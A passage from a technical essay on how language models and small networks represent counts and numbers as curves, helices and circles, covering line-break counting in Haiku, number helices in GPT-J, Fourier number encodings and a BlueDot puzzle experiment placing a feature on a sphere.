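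Several attention heads build the curve together. For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head attends to the preceding newline, and after that it spreads its attention over recent tokens, so its output depends on roughly how many tokens the line holds. The head in effect multiplies this number by about four characters per token and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Each head in the first layer contributes an almost straight piece, but the heads switch from the newline to recent tokens at different points in the line, so their sum is curved.

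### Why a curve works better than a straight line

One advantage of a curve is that it can keep neighbouring counts further apart than a straight line can. A model can't use larger and larger activations for larger counts, because it rescales activations before each layer reads them. Suppose all 150 counts must lie within a distance of 1 of the origin. On a straight line, evenly spaced neighbours can be at most 2/149 ≈ 0.013 apart. If count k instead has six coordinates, the cosine and sine of 2k, 4k and 6k degrees, all divided by √3, then every point is exactly 1 from the origin and neighbours are about 0.075 apart, more than five times as far.

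As a side effect, similarity no longer falls steadily with distance. The cosine of the angle between two of these points is −0.44 for counts 37 apart but rises to 0.02 for counts 64 apart. The counts in Haiku have the same kind of rebound, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They show that ringing arises whenever one fits a chain of points, each similar only to its neighbours, into a few dimensions as faithfully as possible.

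The other advantage is in comparing the count with the limit. An attention head compares two tokens through the dot product of a query, computed from the current token, and a key, computed from an earlier one. If both were plain numbers, the head could only multiply them. On the six-coordinate curve, it can turn the three circles by 10, 20 and 30 degrees, which moves every count forward by five. The dot product with the limit's point is then largest when the line is five characters short of the limit:

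| Count | Limit | Product of plain numbers | Dot product after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 1,500 | 0.46 |
| 45 | 50 | 2,250 | 1.00 |
| 45 | 100 | 4,500 | −0.20 |
| 95 | 100 | 9,500 | 1.00 |

The plain product is higher for the half-empty line (third row) than for the nearly full one (second row). This argument applies only to comparisons by attention. A model could also copy the limit to the current token and subtract one plain number from the other, although it would still have trouble telling neighbouring counts apart.

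### Detecting the end of the line

Haiku appears to use such a turn. It stores the width of the preceding line at the newline token, on a second curve. Gurnee and colleagues found that the cosines between the probe directions for counts and widths never exceed about 0.25 in the residual stream. After certain attention heads, which they call boundary heads, transform these directions into queries and keys, the highest cosines are close to 1, and each count matches a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produces almost no match.

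The six-coordinate curve above and the curve in Haiku both allow this. Most strongly curved shapes would not, because no linear operation slides them along themselves.

The model uses several boundary heads with different offsets, because a single head gives nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. The sum of their outputs separates all the relevant distances. Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary to average activations and tested it on real text, it ranked a true line break above a non-break in 91% of pairs.

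To test whether the model uses the count curve, they first set the activations in its subspace to zero in one early layer. This hurt predictions of newlines much more than those of other tokens, so the subspace is fairly specific to line breaks. They then edited the "aluminum" sentence by replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions, in three early layers and at the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This shows that position on the curve affects line breaking, but the evidence comes from only one sentence.

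They also misled the model without editing its activations. In files that list changes to code, the characters "@@" mark the start of a section, so it might make sense to count from them there. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum sentence without changing the length of the line made the counting heads read partly from "@@" instead of the newline and disrupted the model's newline prediction. Most of the 180 other two-character insertions they tried left the newline as the top prediction, and the exceptions were mostly code symbols. This supports their account of the counting heads but provides little evidence about the shape.

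Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to computing by moving points along a shape. Much of the evidence for the turn comes from the weights of the boundary heads. A more direct test would change the angle of the turn and check whether the line breaks move by the corresponding number of characters.

### The same curve in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, but Todd and colleagues found a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 5, the averages for counts up to 150 lie on a helix that makes one turn about every 155 characters. Removing its three main directions raised the model's average error on lines of width 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had no effect.

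They also located the helix with probes for the count and for its cosine and sine. Removing these three directions had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, which suggests that the model hardly needs the helix. The other ablation suggests that the model relies on it, so the conclusion depends on how one finds the subspace.

Fine-tuning the model to match an ideal helix in the probes' directions cut the average error over all widths from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Doing the same in the directions whose removal had done the most harm left the error almost unchanged, at 13.2. Ordinary training on line breaks did better than either, with an error of 4.6. A loss that only spaced the counts evenly along a straight line reached 8.4, so most of the gain did not depend on specifying a curve. As with months, copying only the improved helix into the original model helped little, leaving an error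 of 12.9.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found three attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that count down to the end of a sentence of a requested length. The model also uses these heads when it has to infer the length. For example, after two random strings of equal length, it expects a third to end at about the same point. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from shorter strings, the model ended the third string early, close to the shorter length. In the queries and keys of these heads, the current position and the target length lie on two aligned curves, as in Haiku. But the swap replaced entire activations, so it shows that the model uses the stored length, but not that it relies on the curve.

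*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compares several open models and reports that size alone does not give a model the ability to break lines.

### When the curve becomes useful

*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) points out that measurements on a finished language model show the steady state of a geometry, not how it formed. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari tracked how a geometry formed in a small transformer trained to break lines in synthetic text.

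During a phase change, a rapid shift in training, the transformer developed the count curve and began to break lines accurately. Chaudhari also removed the count subspace at different points in training. Early on, removing it had no effect. As the curve formed and approached its final shape, removing it did more and more damage and made the network less likely to predict a line break.

A single ablation at the end could not have shown this, because very different histories can lead to the same finished network. Here are three invented ones, with the training step at which each change happens:

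| Possible history | Curve forms | Accurate line breaks begin | Ablation starts to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network learns the task through the curve | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| The curve is decorative at first | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| The network learns another method and later switches to the curve | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

At the end of training, ablation does harm in all three. Only repeated ablations, together with measurements of the curve and the accuracy, can tell them apart, and Chaudhari's results fit the first row best. (For numbers and addition, a later section takes up the order in which geometry and ability appear in the language model OLMo-2.)

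The early ablations also serve as a control. If the subspace had contained something else that the network needed from the start, removing it would have done harm before the curve formed. But the gradual increase in damage is more informative than the lack of an early effect, which is not very surprising because ablation can't impair line-break prediction before the network has learned it.

Even that increase could occur because the activations vary more within the subspace as the curve forms, so the same ablation removes more of the activation at later steps. Removing an equally large random part at every step would control for this. Ablation also can't show whether the order of the counts matters. Swapping counts at each stage of training would at least show when the line break starts to move by the right number of characters.

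Chaudhari found that the phase change looks like an escape from a saddle, a nearly flat region of the loss where training slows until the weights move in one of the few directions that lead down. During the phase change, updates to the attention weights were confined to a few directions. Smaller initial weights made the change slower. These findings are consistent with a single change in the weights producing both the curve and the ability, but the two could also be separate results of that change.

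### Brackets, tables, indentation and the size of numbers

Models track many other ordered quantities, and not all form a clean curve. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B on four tasks, one of which, position in a table, involves two quantities. For each quantity, they averaged the activations for each value and counted the dimensions needed to capture 90% of the variation between the averages.

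| Quantity | Values | Dimensions needed | Probe score on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 0–10 | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Column in a table | 0–8 | 1 | over 98% correct |
| Indentation of Python code | 0–5 | 2–3 | 94–95% correct |
| Row in a table | 0–14 | 1–4 | 75–82% correct |
| Size of a number, in powers of ten | 0–8 | 4–5 | R² of 0.54–0.69 |

Bassi and Tomar interpret the first two rows as reproducing the curve found in Haiku. That seems too generous, because averages that need only one dimension lie almost on a straight line, whereas Haiku's counts need six. For brackets, the result may not even show that the depths are in order. In the smaller Gemma model, depth 0 has its own direction, while depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. An outlier and a tight cluster would fit in one dimension regardless of the order within the cluster.

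They suggest that a clean curve forms when a model can tell the value from the token itself. This explanation is hard to accept for brackets, since the same opening bracket can occur at any depth. The outlier at depth 0 might explain why the arrangement looks orderly from the first layers on.

The clearest failure is the size of numbers, whose averages spread over four or five dimensions with no clear order. In Qwen3-4B, some attention heads strongly rearrange the distances between these averages without preserving the order of sizes. For indentation, heads that rearrange the averages just as strongly do preserve their order, as the boundary heads in Haiku do for counts. A head that strongly rearranges a representation is therefore not necessarily computing with an ordered curve.

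Bassi and Tomar's causal test doesn't distinguish the clean cases from the others. They replaced the three main directions at one token with those from a token with a different value, then used a probe to read the original value. For indentation in the smaller Gemma model, accuracy fell from 93% to 43%, while replacing random directions had no such effect. But the probe's R² for the size of numbers also fell sharply, although there was no curve to disrupt. The test shows that a few directions contain most of the information. As Bassi and Tomar acknowledge, it doesn't show that the model uses those directions, because they measured the probe's output rather than the model's.

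Numbers may still have a geometry even though the study found no curve for size. The study gives every number from 10 to 99 the same label, so if a model places numbers around a circle by their last digit, averaging over all of them largely cancels the circle out.

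## Numbers on a helix: found in models and built into their inputs

Researchers find circles when they examine numbers one by one instead of averaging them by size. Kantamneni and Tegmark recorded the activations of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, for the numbers 0 to 360. The strongest short-range patterns repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, the position of the activations along their main direction of variation also increased almost linearly with the number. They combined the circles and the line into a helix and tested whether the model uses it to add. Others have since written such circles directly into a network's inputs, which makes it much easier to be sure that the network reads them.

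### Fitting a helix to GPT-J

The fitted helix has the form worked out earlier for the number 37, with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a term for size. One reason for including 100 is that people write numbers in base 10. A cosine and a sine for each period, plus the size term, make nine functions of the number. Regression finds a direction in the activation space for each function. The predicted activation for 37 is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its function's value at 37.

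To test the prediction, they inserted it into the model. For the question 12 + 48, for example, they would replace the activation at the token "12" with the predicted activation for 37 and measure how much the model's score for 85 rises. The table compares the average rise in the best layer with the rise from inserting the real activation or one of three other approximations.

| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles without the line | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
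|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the real activation. It also does better than the nine directions in which the activations vary most, so it must capture something that matters for addition in particular. For division by 5, a polynomial does equally well, so there is no reason to think the circles matter there.

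A good fit is stronger evidence here than it is for seven weekdays, because nine functions must fit a hundred numbers. When Kantamneni and Tegmark assigned the numbers to the helix in random order, inserting the fit had no effect. When they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and inserted its predictions for the other 20%, it still worked better than the nine main directions. Removing the helix from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation. These tests show that GPT-J reads numbers from the helix when it adds.

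### Does the model turn the helix?

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model then adds the two numbers' angles on each circle, an algorithm known as the Clock. The model would not have to carry a one from the units to the tens, because the angles on the period-100 circle already include the units. For example, 37 and 48 are at 133.2° and 172.8° on that circle, and these angles add up to 306°, the position of 85.

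Much of the evidence comes from the last token of the question, where the model has to produce the answer. A helix for the sum predicts the activation there well, and in some layers its nine functions work better than the 27 main directions. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 appear to build this helix, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into a score for each possible answer.

The model's mistakes also fit this account. More than 70% of the wrong numbers GPT-J gives are off by exactly 10, so the last digit is right. If the model added on a plain number line, most errors would be off by one or two. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried adding on a line fitted to GPT-J's activations. The line fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but for answers below 100 it gave the right sum less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

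They suspect that the model uses the formula for the cosine of a sum to turn the two helices into the third, but they could not isolate that calculation. The helix for the sum also explains less in Llama-3.1-8B, which they attribute to its different kind of MLP. This is a little surprising, because the work on calendar questions showed that Llama's neurons are well suited to the multiplication that the formula requires.

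### Rotation or a collection of rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and came to a different conclusion. They argue that these models combine the effects of many simple rules rather than follow a single algorithm. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this leaves 31 candidates. If a second neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would fit both rules. If a third did the same for numbers from 140 to 165, only 158 would fit all three.

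About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to answer correctly. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to a rule of this kind, but the test was fairly lenient: a neuron counted as a match if the questions that activated it most had more than 60% overlap with those the rule predicts.

To some extent, the two groups are describing the same neurons in different words. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 follows a simple rule, but it could also be reading the period-10 circle. Their main disagreement is over whether the rules share a structure. In GPT-J they seem to. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of its most important neurons using only the four periods and a linear term, and replacing the real inputs with these formulas preserved about 75% of the performance. So I would not follow Nikankin and colleagues in calling GPT-J's rules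 unrelated. The case for a single rotation algorithm is weaker for Llama, and Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves think it likely that Llama uses a modified one.

### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva's *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* describes yet another geometry, with separate circles for the units, tens and hundreds digits. Their probes recovered every digit of a number in 91% of cases in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy was below about 20%, and a probe for a single circle containing all 2,000 numbers succeeded less than 1% of the time.

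Digit circles are very similar to the circles of the helix. The units circle is the period-10 circle. The tens circle places 39 at 108°, because its tens digit is 3, and 40 at 144°. The period-100 circle places them at 140.4° and 144°. The two accounts therefore differ mainly in whether the numbers within each ten share one angle or are spread out.

To test whether the model uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave Llama questions such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change it by 5. Moving the tens digit should change the answer to 325, but half a turn on a period-100 circle would also change 75 to 25, so this test can't distinguish the two accounts. The model gave exactly the expected number only 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, though about half of its answers were close. Edits along a straight line succeeded less than 1%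 of the time.

The success rate may be low partly because the circles encode overlapping information. Changing the last digit from 5 to 0 makes an odd number even. The edit moved the point on the period-10 circle but was not designed to change the period-2 circle, which may still have indicated an odd number. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may store the number redundantly, and that some information may have left the token before they edited it in layer 3.

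### A periodic pattern that a probe can't use

Researchers often look for number circles with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the activations repeat with each period. A peak at 10 suggests a circle for the last digit, but a peak can also appear without a circle. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at 2, 5 and 10 almost everywhere they looked, including in old word embeddings and in a simple count of how often each number appears in text. The count contains no circles, and its peaks are presumably there because people write round numbers more often.

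It is easy to construct a peak that is of no use for telling odd numbers from even ones. Here are two ways to represent the numbers 0 to 999 with a single coordinate:

| Number | First layout: n, plus 4 if odd | Second layout: n/1000, plus 4 if odd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.001 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.003 |
| … | … | … |
| 998 | 998 | 0.998 |
| 999 | 1,003 | 4.999 |

With one coordinate, a linear probe is a cut-off. In the second layout, any cut-off between 1 and 4 separates odd from even perfectly. In the first, the best cut-off gets 503 of the 1,000 numbers right, because odd and even numbers are interleaved along almost the entire line. Yet the first layout has a clear peak at period 2, with 25 times the power of the neighbouring frequencies. This peak has more power than the second layout's, 6,250 compared with about 4,000, although the second layout's peak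 stands out much more from its surroundings.

The power at period T, taken together with the power at the shorter periods T/2, T/3 and so on, depends on how far apart the averages for the different remainders are. For a linear probe to work, numbers with the same remainder must also lie close together, at least in the direction that separates the averages. Fu and colleagues prove that the power can be arbitrarily large while every linear classifier is hardly better than guessing.

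They also prove the converse, that no linear probe can beat guessing if there is no power at these periods. This is true of logistic regression, the kind of probe they use, but not of every cut-off. For example, if four even numbers are represented by the values 0, 0, 0 and 3 and four odd numbers by 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, both averages are 0.75, so there is no power at period 2, but a cut-off at 0.25 sorts seven of the eight correctly.

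The same thing happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM's number embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's. But probes for the last digit were about 87% accurate on the transformer (a score of 85, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect) and near chance on the LSTM. Giving the LSTM residual connections, as in a transformer, largely fixed the problem.

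They then changed the transformer's training text. The peaks survived every change, but the probe scores did not:

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4 |
| No more than one number in each passage | 45.0 |
| Numbers exchanged between passages, keeping their sequence | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random one, keeping overall frequencies | about 0 |

The transformer therefore learns usable digits from both the words around a number and other numbers nearby. How often each number occurs is enough to produce the peaks.

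Training on addition alone can also produce usable digits, depending on how the tokenizer splits numbers. If each token holds up to three digits, a sum such as 617 + 538 at the end of a longer number gives 155 and carries a one, so the network has to learn addition that wraps around at 1,000. In every network trained on such long sums, probes for the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect. When every number and every sum fitted into a single token, nothing wrapped around, and the probes' accuracy stayed close to chance.

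Fu and colleagues call linearly separable digits functional, but a probe shows only that a later layer could read them. Some evidence suggests that they help a model learn addition. When the team fine-tuned its models to add long numbers, the one first trained on unchanged text learned much faster than the one first trained on random numbers. But the models could also have differed in other ways, since the faster one had learned from text in which the numbers made sense.

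### Transplanting number embeddings

An earlier experiment tested more directly whether a network can benefit from a number geometry it did not learn itself. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, trained GPT-2 small from scratch to add numbers up to 260, and it reached 53.95% accuracy. They then trained it again from random weights, except for the token embeddings, which they copied from the pretrained model and kept fixed. This network reached 100% accuracy with all five random seeds.

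The pretrained embeddings have strong components with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the network learned to use them. This is likely but not certain, because the embeddings also contain the size of each number and other information from pretraining. Filtering out the periodic components before freezing the embeddings would test the conclusion.

They did apply such filters to a larger pretrained GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on addition, but to its layers' outputs rather than its embeddings. Removing the slow waves from the MLP outputs cut accuracy from 99.7% to 35.9%, with answers typically off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing the fast waves from the attention outputs cut accuracy to 78.4%, with errors smaller than 6. One would expect this pattern if slow waves encode rough size and fast waves encode the last digit.

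### Writing the circles into the input

In 2025 the same group went further and replaced learned number embeddings with a formula. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, give every number the same placeholder token and add a cosine and a sine for each digit. For whole numbers the periods are 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each decimal place adds a shorter one. The number 4.17 uses periods of 0.1, 1 and 10:

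(−0.31, −0.95; 0.48, 0.88; −0.87, 0.50).

The short periods are necessary for precision. The numbers 4.17 and 4.18 are only 0.36° apart on the period-10 circle but 36° apart on the period-0.1 circle.

The network's output is also geometric, with two coordinates in the final activation for each digit of the answer. The ten possible digits are assigned evenly spaced points on a circle, and the network's prediction is the digit whose point best matches the coordinates. Training adjusts the network so that each pair of coordinates points to the correct digit.

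On six-digit decimal addition, a network with 38 million parameters reached 99% accuracy after training on 6,400 examples. Networks with ordinary tokens needed 409,600, or 64 times as many. The table compares final accuracies.

| Encoding | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |
| One token per digit | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
| Ordinary tokens of several digits | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |

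When Zhou and colleagues based the encoding on a period of 5 instead of 10, accuracy on decimal addition fell to 1.52%. A circle with period 5 puts the digits 2 and 7 at the same point, so the network can't tell them apart. The drop confirms that the network gets the digits from the circles, but it is weak evidence about whether circles are a good shape for them, because the change removed information as well as altering the shape.

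They also gave the network the digits as plain numbers, so that 567 became (5, 6, 7). This reached 99.3% after 100 passes through the training data, while FoNE did better after six. However, the plain encoding has an unrelated weakness. The network rescales its activations, which makes 888 and 999 almost identical because their vectors differ only in length. A fairer control would keep the ten points on each circle but assign the digits to them in a scrambled order.

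### Addition is easy on circles, multiplication is not

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, point out that the advantage of circles depends on the operation. To add two numbers, a network can add their angles on each circle separately. To multiply 48 by 37, it would have to add up 37 copies of the angle for 48. For that it needs 37 as a count rather than an angle, and any error in the angle for 48 becomes 37 times as large. They argue that a network has to convert the circles back into digits, multiply those, and convert the result into circles again. Encoding the logarithm of each number would turn multiplication into addition of angles but make addition hard.

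They tested FoNE in small language models trained on several numerical tasks and ordinary text together, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. They compared it with their own encoding, BitTokens, which gives the network the 64 binary digits a computer uses to store the number, along with those of its reciprocal.

| Encoding | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 76.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% |
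| One token per digit | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| BitTokens | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% |

The argument predicts FoNE's weakness in multiplication and division. That it also trailed in addition is more surprising, because addition suits circles best. It remained behind even when the model trained on addition alone, so competition from the other tasks can't fully explain the result. The much wider range of numbers may be part of the reason. Circles are neither necessary nor sufficient for learning to add.

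### When the encoding is the only source

A network that adds numbers correctly with FoNE must use the circles at its input, because all numbers share the same placeholder token and only the circle coordinates distinguish 37 from 48. The transplanted GPT-2 embeddings don't guarantee this, because a network could recognize 37 from their other dimensions. Neither does a training loss that pulls numbers towards a helix, since the network can keep a second copy of the number elsewhere, just as toy network C keeps a one-hot copy of the weekday.

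The guarantee covers only the first of the three strengths of use, in which the network reads the position as a label. The network could convert the circles into some other code in its first layers, add in that code without rotating anything, and then convert the result back to circles, as the output format requires. To find out whether it does, one would have to run the same tests as on GPT-J, for example by looking for a layer where the angles of the two numbers combine into the angle of their sum.

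Even at the input, it is unclear which circle the network uses for which digit. The period-100 circle alone determines the last two digits of a whole number, but consecutive numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the period-10 circle. One could test this by turning only the period-10 circle from its position for 37 to its position for 38. If the last digit of the answer goes up by one, the network uses the period-10 circle for the units digit.

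## A small classifier taught to put "country" on a sphere or a helix

A network may not use a shape imposed on one of its middle layers, because other channels in that layer can carry the same information. An encoding that is the network's only source for a number doesn't have this problem. In a 2026 experiment, a small network learned to arrange one feature almost perfectly on a sphere, but changing a text's position on the sphere hardly changed the output. Position had more effect only after further losses trained the network to use the sphere, rather than just to form it.

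The network is a small text classifier, not a language model. It was an answer to *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a public competition run by BlueDot, which offers courses on AI safety.

### The puzzle

BlueDot gave entrants a trained network that labels short texts. A frozen sentence encoder turns each text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer MLP turns these into eight scores, one for each yes/no feature, such as whether the text mentions a food or a country. The puzzle concerns the 64 activations after the third layer, from which a linear probe can read only seven of the eight features.

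The eighth feature is country. *One axis and two features*, one of the published solutions, measures probes by their AUC, which is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text with the feature than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For country, a linear probe reached 0.487 and a non-linear one 0.987.

*BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission*, a prize-winning entry, found the information about country in a plane. Texts that mention a country lie near the centre and the others lie further out. Moving the country texts outwards flipped the network's answer for country in 99.2% of cases, and moving the others inwards flipped it in 82.1%. The other seven answers changed in about 1% of cases. BlueDot's network therefore uses the distance from the centre to decide whether a text mentions a country. The direction from the centre shows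 whether the text mentions a food and what its sentiment is.

BlueDot also asked entrants to train a network with an even stranger representation. One entrant kept the encoder and the five layers, and chose a sphere and a helix as target shapes before training.

### Two shells around the same centre

The entrant reserved three of the 64 channels for a code, a point in three-dimensional space. For the sphere, the code is

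r × (√(1 − z²) cos θ, √(1 − z²) sin θ, z),

where θ and z give the direction from the centre and r the distance. Country texts should lie at a small r and all other texts at a larger one, with both groups spread over every direction.

For the helix, the code starts from a point on a coil, (cos t, sin t, pt), where p sets how steeply the coil rises, then moves a distance ρ perpendicular to the coil. Country texts should lie in a thin tube around the coil, and other texts in a wider tube around it. The entrant first tried a helix with three turns, but the later layers did not learn to read it reliably, so the final helix has one turn.

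In both shapes, the label depends on distance alone. On the sphere, the two groups have the same centre and are symmetric about it, so a linear probe given only the code can do no better than chance. If country texts had filled the northern half of the sphere and the others the southern half, a single direction would have separated them, and the sphere would have been unnecessary.

### A shape without a reader

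The entrant built the network up in stages. In the first stage, the bottleneck, the network computes three numbers from the previous layer, and a fixed formula turns them into a point on the shape. This restricts the representation less than it seems to, because the network also sets r, the distance from the centre. A direction and a distance together can specify any point in a solid ball.

Without a loss on the shape, the arrangement was the reverse of the intended one. On the sphere, the radius predicted country with an AUC of 0.20, so the country text lay further from the center than the non-country text in about 80% of pairs. The network still recognized countries almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9995.

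The next stage spread the codes over the shape. The data contain no target position for any text, so the entrant could not simply pull each text to its place. Instead, the training sampled as many points from the target shape as there were texts in a batch and used optimal transport, which looks for the cheapest way to match two sets of points:

coverage loss = smallest possible Σ Pᵢⱼ × cost(codeᵢ, targetⱼ).

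Here Pᵢⱼ is the share of code i that goes to target point j, and the cost grows with the distance between them. Every code and every target point must be matched in full. Suppose that there are two target points, one at each pole of the sphere. If both codes sit at the north pole, one match is free, but the other has to cross the whole sphere. The loss falls to zero only when one code moves to the south pole. (The actual loss also includes a smoothing term that makes the matching quick to compute.)

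This loss spread the codes evenly but ignored their labels. In the third stage, the entrant replaced it with two separate matchings, one between country texts and the inner shell and one between the remaining texts and the outer shell. Two more losses acted on each text separately. One only pushed the text to be closer to its own shell than to the other, while the second pulled it towards its shell's exact radius. If the inner radius were 0.5 and the outer one 1.5, a country text at 0.8 would already be closer to the inner shell, but the second loss would still pull it towards 0.5.

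The entrant tested whether the later layers use the code by replacing it with points sampled from the inner shell and then from the outer shell, while leaving the other 61 channels unchanged. The table lists the difference in the country score between the two replacements as the effect of the edit. Coverage is 1 if the codes are spread evenly. For the sphere, it only checks the angle θ, so it would miss a collapse onto the equator.

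| Stage | Sphere: AUC of the radius | Sphere: coverage | Sphere: effect of the edit | Helix: AUC of the radius | Helix: coverage | Helix: effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck only | 0.2021 | 0.7971 | 0.0187 | 0.1182 | 0.6561 | 0.0357 |
| Coverage loss | 0.5585 | 0.9991 | 0.0206 | 0.3095 | 0.9942 | 0.0368 |
| Class-wise losses | 0.9998 | 0.9970 | 0.0188 | 0.9996 | 0.9953 | 0.0389 |

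After the third stage, the sphere is nearly perfect, but moving a text from one shell to the other changes the country score by only 0.0188, which would turn a probability of 50% into 50.5%. The effect was just as small when the arrangement was still backwards, so the classifier's use of the shape did not change as the fit improved over the three stages.

This is because the later layers could already give the right answer without the code, since a probe on the layer's other 61 channels read country with an AUC of 0.9998. Once the prediction loss is close to its minimum, it provides almost no pressure to learn a second way of reading the same label. The second way is also harder, because computing a distance from a centre takes several neurons, while reading a copy along one direction takes a weighted sum.

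Larger networks have even more room for copies of a feature. Ye (2026) reserved 16 of a language model's 3,072 residual-stream dimensions for flags that mark which concepts are active, but notes that the model could encode the same concepts in the other 3,056 and not use the flags.

### Losses that reward use

In the fourth stage, the entrant added a loss on the edit, called causal pressure. Training replaces the code with a point from the inner shell and then with one from the outer shell, keeping the other 61 channels fixed. The loss trains the network to give a high country score for the inner point and a low one for the outer point, and penalizes any change in the other seven scores.

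A separate step, tail fitting, freezes the first three layers and trains only the last two. They must predict country from the code and the text's 61 other channels, and again with those channels replaced by their batch average. With the averages, only the code differs from text to text, so the layers have to use it to predict country. The entrant also trained the country score to follow a formula that depends only on the code's distance from the two target radii.

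The remaining additions attacked the copies. An adversary, here a linear classifier, learns to predict country from all 64 channels, while the layers below learn to make it fail:

loss for the layers below = all other losses − λ × error of the adversary.

The entrant also penalized any single channel that correlated with country and brought back the coverage loss from the second stage. In the fifth and last stage, the entrant added another adversary that receives only the 61 channels outside the code.

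| Measure | Sphere: class-wise losses | Sphere: stage four | Sphere: stage five | Helix: class-wise losses | Helix: stage four | Helix: stage five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the edit | 0.0188 | 3.0845 | 3.5004 | 0.0389 | 1.8980 | 2.6884 |
| AUC of the radius | 0.9998 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.9996 | 0.9940 | 0.9927 |
| Linear probe, all 64 channels | 0.9998 | 0.5743 | 0.6204 | 0.9997 | 0.6710 | 0.5992 |
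| Probe, other 61 channels | 0.9998 | 0.5758 | 0.5728 | 0.9996 | 0.6071 | 0.5681 |
| Coverage | 0.9970 | 0.9993 | 0.9997 | 0.9953 | 0.7510 | 0.7787 |

An edit of 3.50 would raise a probability from 50% to 97%. The sphere's fit hardly changed between the third and fifth stages, although only the fifth-stage network uses the sphere.

Getting the classifier to use the helix made the shape worse. Coverage fell, and the average error in the distance from the coil rose from 0.10 to 0.21. The corresponding error for the sphere fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.12.

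The fourth stage introduced several losses together, so we don't know which of them made the network use the code. It may have been causal pressure, which is the obvious candidate, or it may have been enough for the adversaries to remove the copies, since the network would then have had to get the country label from the code to reduce the ordinary prediction loss. Training one network with only the adversaries and another with only causal pressure would show whether either is enough on its own.

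Applying the adversary to all 64 channels also limits where the recipe could work. The adversary is a linear classifier, and it leaves the sphere intact because it can't read a distance from a centre. But it could easily read a weekday from a circle, so training against it would penalise the circle as well as the copies. For weekdays, the adversary would make sense only if it were restricted to the other channels.

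Another entrant had less success removing copies. *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* describes an attempt to store sentiment as a ring in two dimensions of the same layer. The ring formed, and its radius gave the sentiment with a score of 0.98, but a linear probe on the whole layer still scored 0.93. A stronger adversary ruined the whole layer. The entrant avoided this by putting the ring in two reserved dimensions of the difference between two successive layers, but the full difference still carried sentiment linearly.

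Putting country on a sphere or a helix also made the classifier worse overall. Mean AUC over the eight labels fell from 0.9975 in the first stage to 0.9674 in the last for the sphere, and from 0.9963 to 0.9576 for the helix. The AUC for country stayed at 0.9996 for the sphere and 0.9949 for the helix, so nearly all of the drop was in the other seven labels. For the sphere, their average AUC fell from about 0.997 to 0.963, which means the network ranked a text without the label above a text with it in 3.7% of pairs, up from 0.3%.

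### Testing the finished networks

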